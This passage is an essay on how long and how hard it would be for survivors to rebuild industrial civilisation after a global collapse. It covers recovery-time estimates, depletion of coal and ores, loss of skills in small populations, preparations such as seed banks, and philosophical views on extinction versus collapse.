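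For the last step, Jehn starts from pre-industrial societies in which 50 to 80% of workers farmed. That share began to fall around 1500, slowly for about 300 years and then quickly for 200. China cut its share from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could copy methods from countries that had already industrialised. Survivors of a global collapse would have no industrialised countries to learn from, so he keeps 500 years as his estimate.

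A more serious problem is that the three figures measure how long each change took once it was under way, and leave out the time before the next one began. People in the Near East started to domesticate crops about 11,600 years ago, so all three changes took more than twice as long the first time as Jehn allows. Rome was a large state with writing, money and officials some 1,700 years before Britain industrialised, and most of that gap is missing from Jehn's total. Jehn acknowledges that no society went through all three changes at these speeds. He also assumes favourable conditions, such as a climate as warm and stable as the Holocene's.

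He is unsure whether two of the steps would happen at all. He thinks the first has a low chance of happening again because people lived for some 200,000 years without farming, and he finds the last hard to judge. He is more confident about the middle step because complex states arose independently in China, Europe and the Americas. His estimate of 5,000 years is best read as the time recovery would take if it happened.

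Most survivors would probably still have farming, so only the last two steps would remain, which would take about 3,000 years. If pre-industrial states survived somewhere, the same method gives an estimate of 500 years.

### Was the first industrial revolution lucky?

Rodriguez also starts with hunter-gatherers, but she expects farming to return within years wherever the climate suits it, so her estimate is effectively how long farmers without industry would take to rebuild it.

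The first time, getting from farming to industry took roughly 10,000 years. She treats this as the average and assumes that industrialisation has the same small chance of beginning in any year. If the average wait is *m* years, then:

chance that industry has begun within *t* years = 1 − e^(−t/m)

With an average of 10,000 years, the chance is about 5% after 500 years, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. (Rodriguez says she wanted half of all "re-run histories" to industrialise, which would need an average of about 14,400 years if the deadline were 10,000. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.)

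But Britain may have been lucky to industrialise as early as it did. If the chance of industrialising that early was only one in ten, the average wait would be about 90,000 years, with a 90% chance of it taking between 4,400 and 280,000 years.

Historians disagree about how much industrialisation depended on luck. Some think that a growing population with money to spend was enough, in which case Rome or China might well have industrialised first. Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), China had blast furnaces, printing with movable type and water-powered textile machinery. The number of registered households rose from 6.2 million in 980 to 17.5 million in 1101. Growth later stalled, and the dynasty's southern successor fell in the thirteenth century.

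Others think Britain had a rare combination of advantages. Coal was cheap and labour was expensive, so it paid to build machines that burned coal and replaced workers. Britain also had colonies, educated inventors and a culture that valued experiment. Rodriguez adopts this view for her pessimistic estimate.

In a 2019 talk, the philosopher Karim Jebari argued that history suggests industrialisation depended on luck, because many societies invented farming on their own but only one invented modern industry, even though China and Bengal seem to have had most of the conditions usually cited for it. MichaelA (2020), in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, replies that industry may have spread too fast for anyone else to invent it. Separate inventions of farming could be thousands of years apart, whereas British methods reached other countries within decades. This is a good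 explanation of why nobody industrialised independently after Britain, but it doesn't explain why nobody had done so before.

A single case can't establish how long industrialisation takes on average. On Rodriguez's assumptions, the probability of industrialising in a given year around the 10,000th is about (1/m)e^(−10,000/m), where m is the average wait in years. This probability is only 3.7 times as high for an average wait of 10,000 years as for one of 90,000. Even this modest evidence for the shorter wait is doubtful, because people in a world without industry would not be asking how long it takes to rebuild it.

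Assuming a constant chance is also odd, because it makes industry as likely to begin in the first year of farming as in the ten-thousandth. A few scattered villages could not build and supply a steam engine factory.

### Dividing by a speed-up

Survivors would inherit some advantages that the first farmers lacked, but they would also face some disadvantages. Rodriguez expresses these as five factors, where 2 means that recovery goes twice as fast as the first time and 0.5 means half as fast.

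| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover machines and materials, set against scarcer natural resources | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Knowledge, mainly from books and surviving objects | 1.1 | 2 |
| Population growth, helped by hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 | 10 |
| Possible rejection of technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| All five multiplied together | 2.7 | 90 |

She says she added the factors to get a total speed-up of 3 to 90, but adding them would give 8.6 to 17.5, so she must have multiplied. Dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7 gives her optimistic range of about 100 to 3,700 years. Dividing 90,000 years by the same numbers gives her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

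Some of these factors overlap, so multiplying them double-counts the shared advantages and makes recovery look faster than it would be. Knowledge of germs, for example, appears under both books and population growth, and the scientific method counts as a cultural value although survivors would learn much of it from books.

Her guess about institutions has by far the largest effect. If each factor takes a middle value (the geometric mean of its low and high figures), institutions alone multiply the pace by seven, while the other four factors together roughly double it. Without the institutions factor, the other four would multiply the pace by between 0.54 and 9. The optimistic range would then be 1,100 to 18,000 years, and at the slow end survivors would take almost twice as long as people did the first time.

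Rodriguez bases this guess on how long institutions last. Many of today's norms have religious roots going back centuries or millennia, and Western governments still resemble Roman ones in some ways. She also thinks medieval people would have progressed much faster with the scientific method. She calls the view very speculative.

The assumption that surviving institutions would multiply the pace of recovery by five is more plausible for a quick recovery than for a slow one. Courts, property law and the habit of experiment might well last for a century without industry, but the 3,700-year figure requires them to sustain that effect throughout. Britain's towns and everyday use of coins lasted only a few decades after Roman rule ended.

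The ranges are too wide because their ends combine all the lowest factors or all the highest. Middle values for all five factors give a speed-up of about 16, which means a recovery time of about 640 years on the optimistic assumption or 5,800 on the pessimistic one. But the ranges are too narrow for any single recovery, because they cover only the average time and leave out variation due to chance. If the average were 3,700 years, one recovery in twenty would take longer than 11,000.

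The 100-year figure is hard to believe after a severe collapse because the population would need time to grow. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez calculates that a population could grow tenfold in about 100 years at the record rate of the 1960s, or in about 240 years at a slower rate that she associates with early farmers. At the slower rate, about 1% a year, 800,000 survivors would need about 250 years to reach 10 million, roughly the population of Britain in 1800. If 800 million people survived, the population would not need to grow first.

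She is also vague about what counts as recovery. She writes of recovering current technology, but her 10,000-year estimate only runs to the start of industrialisation, and Britain took about two more centuries to reach today's technology. One commenter on the draft takes recovery to mean something like the technology of 1945. Adding two centuries would triple an estimate of 100 years but hardly change an estimate of 33,000 years.

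Another commenter thinks that even hunter-gatherers could rebuild industry in about 200 years, taking at most 100 to reach something like ancient Athens and another 100 to industrialise. The commenter argues that progress used to be slow because people had to invent each technology and rulers didn't think invention was worth paying for, but that rulers who knew cannons and aircraft were possible would spend heavily to get them. The point about motivation is reasonable, but the commenter also assumes that survivors would have plenty of old machines to study and diagrams of how to build them.

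Rodriguez wrote the draft between October 2019 and April 2020. In the 2021 interview, her best guess was that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at the longest, less than the top of even her optimistic range. When she posted the draft, more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts of it were likely to be "substantially wrong". By then she had also become somewhat more pessimistic because of the prospect of extreme, lasting warming.

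None of the five factors covers climate. The 10,000 years in her calculation is how long industry took to arise in the stable climate of the Holocene. A hotter climate that halved the pace of recovery would double all her estimates. If it made farming impossible, the calculation would not work, because it starts from the return of farming.

### Would recovery come before natural extinction?

A slow recovery leaves more time for an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption to kill everyone. Rodriguez therefore estimates the chance that recovery would come first. Suppose recovery takes *m* years on average, so that its chance in any year is 1/m, and let *μ* be the yearly risk of natural extinction. The chance that recovery comes first is its share of the two yearly chances combined:

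chance of recovering first = (1/m) ÷ (1/m + μ) = 1 ÷ (1 + μm)

Her values for *μ* come from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk *μ* is constant, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving this long would be roughly one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. Applying the one-in-ten standard to the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* emerged gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

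If recovery takes 3,700 years on average and the annual risk is 1 in 14,000, *μm* is 0.264, so the chance of recovering first is 1/1.264, or 79%. The table gives this chance for both ends of Rodriguez's two ranges.

| Average recovery time | Risk of 1 in 14,000 a year | Risk of 1 in 87,000 | Risk of 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 years | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
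| 3,700 years | 79% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 33,000 years | 30% | 73% | 96% |

Rodriguez's figures differ from these by up to two percentage points because of rounding. Her headline estimate of 97 to 99.99% uses the lowest risk. She labels 1 in 14,000 as the rate for *Homo sapiens* and 1 in 870,000 as the rate for the whole genus, but the two rates also use very different standards of proof. If both used the one-in-ten standard, they would differ by a factor of ten instead of about sixty.

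All three rates are upper limits, so the true natural risk is probably smaller. People can only measure their species' record if the species has survived, which might make the past look safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that this bias made little difference unless a species needs a very long and nearly fixed time to become able to do such research, which they consider implausible. In their simplest model, allowing for the bias raises the strictest limit by a factor of only about 1.2.

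The natural extinction rates exclude dangers that people create, including climate change and nuclear or biological war. Survivors of a global collapse could still face leftover weapons, and the climate could be hotter than at any time in the 2 million years used to estimate the lowest rate. The formula also assumes that recovery remains equally possible every year, however long it takes. It gives the chance that natural extinction doesn't come first, which equals the chance of recovery only if nothing else can prevent recovery.

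Lasting warming could lead to extinction indirectly, by keeping people vulnerable for a very long time. If heat prevented farming everywhere for 100,000 years, foragers would have to survive that long before recovery could start. Their chance of doing so would be e^(−100,000μ), which is 89% at the lowest of the three risks, 32% at the middle one and less than 0.1% at the highest. Only extreme warming, well above 3°C, seems capable of preventing farming for that long.

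### A society that keeps collapsing

The estimates so far assume one collapse followed by an uninterrupted recovery. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates societies that can collapse repeatedly over 1,000 years. It uses ten imagined futures for humanity, partly to work out how often a distant civilisation would be detectable from Earth.

The model tracks a society's technology, *T*, and its stock of resources, *R*. In each active year:

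T next year = T + r

R next year = R − δ

Here *r* is the yearly growth in technology and *δ* is the amount of resources the society uses each year. The society collapses when its resources run out, or at random with a fixed yearly probability. A collapse destroys a set share of its technology and leaves it without usable resources. The society then lies dormant for a set number of years, with nothing changing, before it gets back part of its original resources and starts to grow again.

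In the fourth scenario, called "Living with the Land", the society begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so the stock lasts 240 years. After 100 dormant years, the society gets back 10% of the original stock, or 60 units, which lasts only 24 years. It then collapses and repeats this 124-year cycle. Six of these 24-year periods fit into the 1,000 years, so the society is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, or about 38% of the time. This is the lowest share of the ten scenarios.

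Blanco and colleagues count a society as active whenever it has any resources left, even if it has not recovered its technology. In this scenario, technology starts at 1 and grows by 0.006 a year, reaching 2.44 just before the first collapse at 240 years. Each collapse leaves only a fifth of it, and each later 24-year active period adds just 0.144. Technology never returns to its starting level after the first collapse, peaking at 0.63 in the second active period, 0.27 in the third and about 0.18 in the later ones.

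The model can't show how long recovery takes, because its recovery delays are assumptions. Blanco and colleagues chose delays of 0 to 100 years to suit each scenario's form of government, supposing for instance that a single ruler could organise rebuilding faster than a divided elite. They state that these values are "not based on empirical observation". By comparison, Egypt took at least 140 years to reunify after the Old Kingdom, and the Greeks were without writing for about 400 years.

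The result depends heavily on the length of the dormant period. If it were 50 years instead of 100 in the fourth scenario, the society would be active 48% of the time under the same rules. If it were five years, the society would be active more than 85% of the time.

The chosen values also largely determine how many scenarios collapse. Seven of the ten collapse in every run. In six of those, the society uses resources fast enough to exhaust them within 1,000 years. The seventh has a 0.5% chance of a random collapse each year, so its chance of avoiding one for the whole period is less than 1%. The two scenarios that never collapse use up no resources.

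The model is more useful for showing how depleted resources could affect a recovery. Blanco and colleagues find that the rate of resource use and the share of the stock that returns after a collapse usually have the largest effects, sometimes with sharp thresholds. In the fourth scenario, the active share rises from 38% to about 70% if 80% of the stock returns instead of 10%. A society that rebuilt its industry on what the first one left behind might run short much sooner. But better technology never enlarges the stock in this model, a simplification the researchers acknowledge. A real society could learn to recycle metals or generate power from sunlight.

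### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Start | Target | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Crunch | Hunting and gathering | Today's rich countries | About 5,000 years (3,400 to 8,500) | Each step takes as long as in the past, with no waits in between |
| Rodriguez, optimistic | Hunting and gathering, with farming back within years | Industry, loosely defined | 100 to 3,700 years | The first industrial revolution came about when one would expect |
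| Rodriguez, pessimistic | The same | The same | 1,000 to 33,000 years | The first industrial revolution came unusually early |
| Blanco and colleagues | A society with working technology | Any resources above zero | Active for 38 to 100% of 1,000 years | Recovery delays of 0 to 100 years, chosen in advance |

The first two estimates are easier to compare if both start from a farming society without industry. Jehn's last two steps then take about 3,000 years, which falls within both of Rodriguez's ranges. This agreement is weak support for either estimate, because both rely on the same single industrial revolution and they differ greatly on how much surviving books and machines would speed up progress. Jehn assumes no speed-up. Applying Rodriguez's speed-up of 2.7 to 90 times would cut his 3,000 years to between 33 and 1,100. Without any speed-up, her optimistic estimate would be 10,000 years.

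## Would lost skills and used-up fuels prevent rebuilding?

Every estimate of how long survivors would take to rebuild industry assumes that they could, but the astronomer Fred Hoyle thought they could not. In a passage from *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), reprinted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*, he argues that no species could climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology without coal, oil and high-grade metal ores. He calls industry a "one-shot affair" because he thinks people have used these up or soon will.

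Fears of running out of fuel predate Hoyle. In the 1860s, Britons debated whether their coal would last (Warde, 2024, *The organic economy*), yet Britain kept burning coal for electricity until September 2024. Hoyle's argument holds for some resources but not others.

### Coal and oil

The world had about 1,070 billion tonnes of proved coal reserves in 2020, the latest year with figures. Britain mined roughly 2 billion tonnes between 1700 and 1850, or about 0.2% of that. The world now burns as much in about three months, and coal demand still grew by 0.7% in 2025 (BOFIT, 2026). Even so, enough coal for another industrial revolution will remain underground for a long time.

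It is less clear whether survivors could reach the coal. Our World in Data's *Coal reserves (anthracite and bituminous)* (2026) defines proved reserves as those that companies can recover "under existing economic and operating conditions". Those conditions include diesel, explosives and excavators, which survivors might not have.

Rodriguez points out that North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in Wyoming, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. This shows that plenty of coal remains near the surface, but survivors would find it harder to use than the mine's output suggests. Miners use enormous machines to strip away tens of metres of rock, and trains carry the coal to distant customers, whereas Britain's early coalfields were close to rivers and the sea. The Wyoming coal is also soft and makes poor coke, the purified fuel that ironworks need.

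Survivors could also mine coal below the surface. By the early eighteenth century, miners in north-east England were working pits about 100 metres deep with picks and horses. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is a guide to rebuilding from scratch, told 80,000 Hours that a lot of coal remains close to the surface in China and Russia. People living far from any coalfield would have the most difficulty.

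Hoyle was closer to the truth about oil. Dartnell thinks survivors would struggle to get much of it, because companies have already taken the deposits that were easiest to reach. Building the World, a university blog, estimates that known reserves will last about 47 years at current rates of use. But Britain industrialised before anyone drilled for oil on a large scale, so a lack of oil would hinder the return of aircraft, tractors and plastics more than the return of factories like those of 1850.

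### How much forest would replace the coal?

People smelted iron with charcoal, which is wood baked without air, long before they used coal. Brazil still makes some of its steel this way. Charcoal crumbles more easily than coke, the fuel made from coal, so the furnaces have to be smaller, but Sweden still made enough charcoal iron to export it throughout the nineteenth century.

The main limit on replacing coal with wood is land. A hectare of managed woodland might yield five tonnes of dry wood a year, which holds about as much energy as 2.5 tonnes of coal. Rodriguez puts Britain's coal production in 1850 at about 50 million tons. Replacing that with wood would have taken about 20 million hectares of woodland, nearly the whole area of Great Britain.

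That is about one hectare per person, since Britain had roughly 21 million people. At the same rate, 80 million survivors would need 80 million hectares, about 2% of the world's present forests. A billion people would need a quarter of the forests, and eight billion would need twice as much forest as exists. Wood could therefore support an industrial society like Britain's in 1850, but only a fairly small one. This is a good reason to take seriously Baum and colleagues' tentative expectation that later civilisations would tend to be smaller, mainly because fossil fuels would be depleted.

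Dartnell expects forest to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two of a collapse that killed most people. As the population recovered, wood would become scarce, as it did around English towns in the sixteenth century. In a hotter world, some of this land might be too dry for trees or burn too often for them to grow back.

William MacAskill has a different worry about charcoal, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *What We Owe the Future*: nobody would have run the first steam engines on such an expensive fuel during the decades it took to improve them. Those engines turned less than 1% of the fuel's energy into useful work, so they made sense mainly at coal mines, where coal was almost free. They pumped water out of the mines, the coal smelted iron, and engineers used the iron to build more engines, so coal, iron and steam engines each made the others cheaper.

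Survivors with drawings of an efficient engine, or an old one to copy, would not have to start with an inefficient one. Whether they could industrialise without cheap coal therefore depends largely on how much they still know.

### Water, wind and the need for heat

Early factories did not need steam. In 1800 waterwheels still supplied several times as much power to British industry as steam engines did. *Wood to coal* describes how steam later allowed factories to be built away from rivers. Electricity would give survivors much the same freedom, because wires can carry power from a river to a town. Baum and colleagues consider hydropower especially promising because it produces far more energy than it takes to build.

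Dartnell suggests attaching generators to windmills of a medieval design. Rodriguez mentions a traditional windmill that produced over 50,000 kilowatt hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. By her figures, an average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt hours of energy a year in all forms, so powering an industrial city would take thousands of these mills, though one could light a village.

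New solar panels would have to come much later. They need extremely pure silicon, and Dartnell thinks only a society that already has plenty of energy could make it. But existing panels could keep working for decades, which would help the first generation.

Fossil fuels would be harder to replace as a source of heat than as a source of motion. Iron, cement, brick and glass all require very high temperatures, and it would be hard to run a blast furnace with mirrors that concentrate sunlight. Survivors would have "few good options but to burn stuff", Dartnell writes in an essay excerpted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015). That would be true at first, but later they could melt scrap steel in electric furnaces. Scandinavian ironworks were smelting ore with hydropower in the early twentieth century, although they still needed some charcoal or coke for the chemical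 reaction.

Dartnell's answer to whether people could industrialise without fossil fuels is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult", as quoted in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*. He was considering a world with no coal within reach. Many survivors would have some, so their prospects would be better.

### Metals and phosphorus

Hoyle's argument is weakest on metals because iron, unlike coal, can be reused. The world's buildings, vehicles and machines contain roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel. If survivors could recover just 1% of it, they could match Britain's 1850 iron output every year for more than a century.

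Rust would not ruin the supply of scrap iron, because rust is iron oxide, much like the ore that people mined. Dartnell says people could smelt the remains of a skyscraper after 1,000 years. Baum and colleagues warn that even medieval European forges could not get hot enough to melt iron, but blacksmiths can reshape it at lower temperatures. Metals used in tiny amounts, such as those in electronics, would be much harder to recover.

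Current figures support Rodriguez's view that enough phosphorus remains for centuries. The US Geological Survey estimates phosphate rock reserves at about 74 billion tonnes, enough for around 300 years of mining at today's rate. But about two-thirds of the reserves are in Morocco and Western Sahara, so most survivors could get phosphate only through long-distance trade.

Turning the rock into good fertiliser also takes sulphuric acid. Most sulphur now comes from refining oil and gas, which would stop in a global collapse, and Rodriguez says people have already dug up most of the easy-to-reach volcanic sulphur. Survivors could roast pyrite ("fool's gold") instead, as nineteenth-century chemical works did.

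### Should people leave coal in the ground for survivors?

MacAskill argues that people should stop mining coal partly so that their descendants could use the remaining shallow deposits to industrialise again. He thinks there may be enough for one more attempt. A Happier World says that 80 million survivors would find it incredibly hard to industrialise if coal were difficult to reach.

The land calculation suggests that this is too pessimistic, because so few people could get the same energy from a small share of the world's forests. Coal would still save them much labour, and a small second industrial revolution would have a modest effect on the climate. All the coal Britain burned up to 1850 released less carbon dioxide than the world now emits from fossil fuels in two months.

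In *William MacAskill*, a review of the book, Clover (2022) objects that many people would find this reason for cutting emissions absurd or too abstract. It is certainly a minor reason next to climate change, which could cause the collapse.

MacAskill has also proposed buying a coal mine to close it. On federal land in the United States this would probably fail, because companies that don't mine can lose their leases. *The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* proposes a government reserve instead. Coal keeps best unmined, since heaps slowly oxidise and can catch fire. A reserve in Wyoming would be of little use to survivors in distant places such as Tasmania.

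### Why small populations can lose skills

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has an influential explanation of how a group can lose knowledge over generations. Most learners end up slightly worse than their teacher, but a few do better, through talent, luck or a new idea, and the next generation can copy them. A large population produces enough of these better learners to make up for the usual losses, but a small one may not.

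Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, expresses this as a formula:

change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here *N* is the number of people learning from one another, *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the best teacher, and *β* is how much the copies vary. The skill survives if the result is zero or more, which requires a population of at least e^(α/β − 0.577). The required population rises very steeply with the difficulty of the skill. About 83 people are enough if *α* is five times *β*, but about 4,550 are needed if it is nine times *β*.

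Whether survivors keep their skills depends on how many of them are in contact, not on the total number alive. A million survivors in isolated villages of 200 would be 5,000 small populations, and each might lose its more difficult skills.

Henrich's main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its population was perhaps 4,000 when Europeans arrived. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and catching scaled fish over the last several thousand years. Tasmanians also had a much smaller range of tools than mainland Australians.

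Critics dispute almost every part of this case. Tasmanians may have given up fish because seals and shellfish offered more fat for less work, and bone tools because they no longer needed the things they used them to make. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argued more generally that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity, but Kline and Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools. Population size probably does affect some skills, but Tasmania is weak evidence for this because nobody can tell whether people forgot how to fish or chose to stop.

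The people of the Torres Islands, in northern Vanuatu, are less likely to have given up canoe building by choice. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1912 that they could no longer build seaworthy canoes, although canoes were obviously useful to them. He thought the specialist builders had died out. Similarly, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many older Inuit in north-west Greenland, and the survivors stopped making kayaks and bows. They relearned these skills about 40 years later from Inuit who arrived from Baffin Island.

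These two losses are more relevant to a collapse than Tasmania's slow decline, because a sudden disaster can kill everyone who knows a craft. Modern industry depends on many such specialists.

### What survivors could learn from books and machines

Rodriguez thinks books would make the crucial difference. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and roughly 700,000 of them are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear allies. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Many of the 2.6 million are small school libraries, but a school chemistry book explains far more chemistry than anyone knew in 1700.

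Dry air can preserve books for centuries, but damp, insects and people burning them for fuel would destroy many within decades. Much of the paper made between about 1850 and the 1980s is acidic and already turning brittle. If rebuilding took 1,000 years, people would have to keep copying the important books, which requires literate communities with some food to spare.

Roman concrete shows that books may not be enough to preserve a skill. The Roman architect Vitruvius wrote down a recipe using lime and volcanic ash, and medieval monks copied his book, but few people who had the text also had the money, the ash or the reason to build on a Roman scale. Rodriguez says that Romans and Torres Islanders both lacked today's libraries, and that people mostly lost the ability to build with concrete until 1824. The gap was shorter than she suggests, since the engineer John Smeaton developed a lime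 that set under water in the 1750s.

Vitruvius's recipe may also have been incomplete. Seymour, Maragh and colleagues (2023) found lumps of lime in Roman concrete which suggest that builders mixed in quicklime while it was still reacting and hot. These lumps help the concrete seal its own cracks. Vitruvius describes lime that workers had soaked in water first, so a reader who followed him exactly would not have mixed in hot quicklime.

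Experts can fail even when they have good instructions. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using published articles alone, and every successful group had been in contact with people who had already built one. Survivors could learn hygiene and crop rotation from a book, but surgery, steelmaking and precision engineering would take them years of failed attempts.

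Leftover machines would fill some of the gaps. The lathes that make other machine parts need an accurate metal screw. Rodriguez says engineers took 200 to 300 years to perfect it, but survivors could salvage one. In the 1980s, a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Prisoners of war made radios with razor blades and pencils, though they often had to salvage the earphones.

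All these people had grown up in an industrial society and knew what they were trying to make. The designer Thomas Thwaites built a toaster from raw materials, and it worked for only 30 seconds, even though he had all of modern Britain to help him. Lost knowledge would probably slow rebuilding more than a shortage of fuel would, and the first two generations would matter most, because people who had used the machines could still teach others.

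### Was the first industrial revolution likely or lucky?

People could have the materials and the books and still not build factories. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a historian's blog, treats the industrial revolution as a switch to entirely new sources of energy rather than an extension of ordinary growth. On this view, Rome's wealth is poor evidence that it was close to industrialising. Rome had large markets and some coal, and the engineer Hero of Alexandria described a spinning steam toy in the first century AD, but the Romans didn't use steam for any significant work.

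Song China is a stronger candidate. By one estimate, it produced 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, more than Britain did in the 1780s, and some of its ironworks burned coal. Other historians think the evidence for this figure is weak. Even if the figure is right, China used coal for heat, not to drive machines. War may have interrupted a process that would have continued, but there is no evidence that steam power was about to appear.

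Baum and colleagues describe two main explanations of why Britain succeeded. Robert Allen (2009) emphasises its cheap coal and expensive labour. Joel Mokyr (2009) emphasises the Enlightenment and the scientific revolution, which gave British entrepreneurs useful knowledge, and the British institutions that let them profit from it. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts thinks both may have mattered.

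If Mokyr is right, survivors who kept scientific books and the habit of experiment would begin with what Britain spent centuries acquiring. Baum and colleagues consider this less likely if most survivors come from communities of subsistence farmers or foragers. Allen's explanation is less encouraging, because energy would probably be expensive. Labour might be scarce after so many deaths, but demand for goods would fall too, so wages could rise or fall.

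However, Allen is explaining why people invented the machines in Britain. Once engineers had made them more efficient, they became profitable in countries with cheaper labour and more expensive coal. The first industrial revolution may well have depended on the luck of Britain's unusual prices, but a second would depend on them much less because survivors could start with the later, better designs.

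Baum and colleagues are more doubtful. In their tentative sketch, a farming society that has lost industry is about as likely never to regain it as to regain it. One reason they give is that a warm period between ice ages may leave only a few thousand years to do so. This fits badly with the models they cite, in which greenhouse gases prolong the present warm period by at least 30,000 years. The sketch also covers survivors in the distant future, who might have no books or memories left.

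Some survivors might reject industry because they blamed it for the collapse. Rodriguez doubts this would prevent rebuilding, since every group would have to refuse indefinitely, and any group that industrialised would gain an advantage over the others.

### Preparations that could help

Seed banks have the best record. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic holds more than a million samples at −18°C. During the Syrian war, researchers lost access to their seed bank in Aleppo. In 2015 they withdrew their duplicates from Svalbard, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later returned fresh seed. But they had aircraft, laboratories and funding. Survivors without ships could not reach Svalbard, so seeds stored in many local banks and farmers' barns would help them more.

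Archives are cheap but almost untested. After the Second World War, Harvard's president asked its chief librarian about microfilming the record of civilisation and burying about ten copies around the United States. The librarian planned for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped the idea because it might cause panic and because university towns would probably escape the bombs. Reading microfilm takes only a lens and a light, whereas digital files need a working computer.

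Choosing and arranging the material well may matter more than having a lot of it. Dartnell says ordinary libraries explain how people do things now, but not the steps for getting there from nothing. He went through a large collection of manuals on simple technology and found about 80% of it useless and 5% superb. A better guide would give the steps in order, along with the mistakes beginners make.

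The only convincing test of such a guide would be to give it to people with basic tools and see what they could make. The philanthropic Future Fund once called for "civilizational recovery drills" of this kind. Dartnell points out that rebuilding a society would take thousands of people and many years, so no drill could be fully realistic. But a dozen volunteers could still find out whether the instructions for making sulphuric acid or a lathe work.

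Foods that need little sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar made from wood and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, would be most useful in a nuclear winter. Jehn and colleagues (2024) simulated seaweed farming in tropical seas after a nuclear war and estimated that production could reach the equivalent of 45% of human food demand within 9 to 14 months, including seaweed used as animal feed and fuel. This would require ropes, boats and trade on a huge scale. Such foods are therefore more likely to prevent a collapse than to speed up recovery from one, and they would be little help against centuries of heat.

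Refuges can work against disease. In 1918, American Samoa kept out the influenza pandemic with a strict quarantine and had no deaths from it, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Sealed shelters have a worse record. In 1991, eight people entered Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, and their oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump in more.

80,000 Hours considers refuges and alternative foods promising but notes that there is little research on them. A bunker might save a few hundred people from a short disaster, but based on Henrich's model, a group that small probably could not maintain many advanced skills. An island or cool region with farms, workshops, schools and a few million people would preserve many more of them.

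## How much is lost if humanity survives but present-day civilisation does not?

Several influential philosophers hold that extinction would be far worse than a collapse from which people recover, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Critics reply that recovery may never come, or that the argument depends on a contested idea of what humanity ought to become.

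### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He considers the difference between the two wars "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thinks most people believe the reverse.

A war that killed 99% of today's population of about 8.3 billion would kill 8.2 billion people, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 83 million more. Parfit's view that the second war would be far worse therefore depends on the people who would have lived later. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If civilisation lasted that long and its whole history were compressed into a day, the part so far would take up about half a second.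 Rendall, a political theorist at the University of Nottingham, quotes an estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99%.

Parfit expects two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count all the happiness that extinction would prevent. The second group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness and cares most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. The highest achievements in all three would come in future centuries.

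These groups might disagree about a collapse without recovery. A population of a hundred million farmers could live contentedly for a million years, experiencing a great deal of happiness but never returning to science. Parfit's comparison also holds only if the survivors of the first war have a long future. If they lived in isolated villages and died out after 2,000 years, his reasoning would make the two wars almost equally bad.

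### What counts as an existential catastrophe?

Later philosophers included the possibility of recovery in their definitions of catastrophe. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, calls a disaster "endurable" if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them all or cripples them irreversibly. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form.

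Ord defines these catastrophes by the loss of humanity's potential, but according to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he doesn't mean that only humans count. He also values animals and the environment, and singles out humanity because humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons.

The EA Forum's entry on the subject adds that an irreversible collapse must be global to count. No past collapse meets this standard. The standard would also be hard to apply to a future collapse, because survivors could never be sure that industry would not return.

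Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares definitions based on lost potential with definitions based on lost expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. Under the second kind of definition, a collapse with even odds of recovery could count as an existential catastrophe as soon as it happened, because it would greatly reduce the expected value of the future. This would hold even if the survivors' descendants later recovered.

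### A 5,000-year setback in a million-year future

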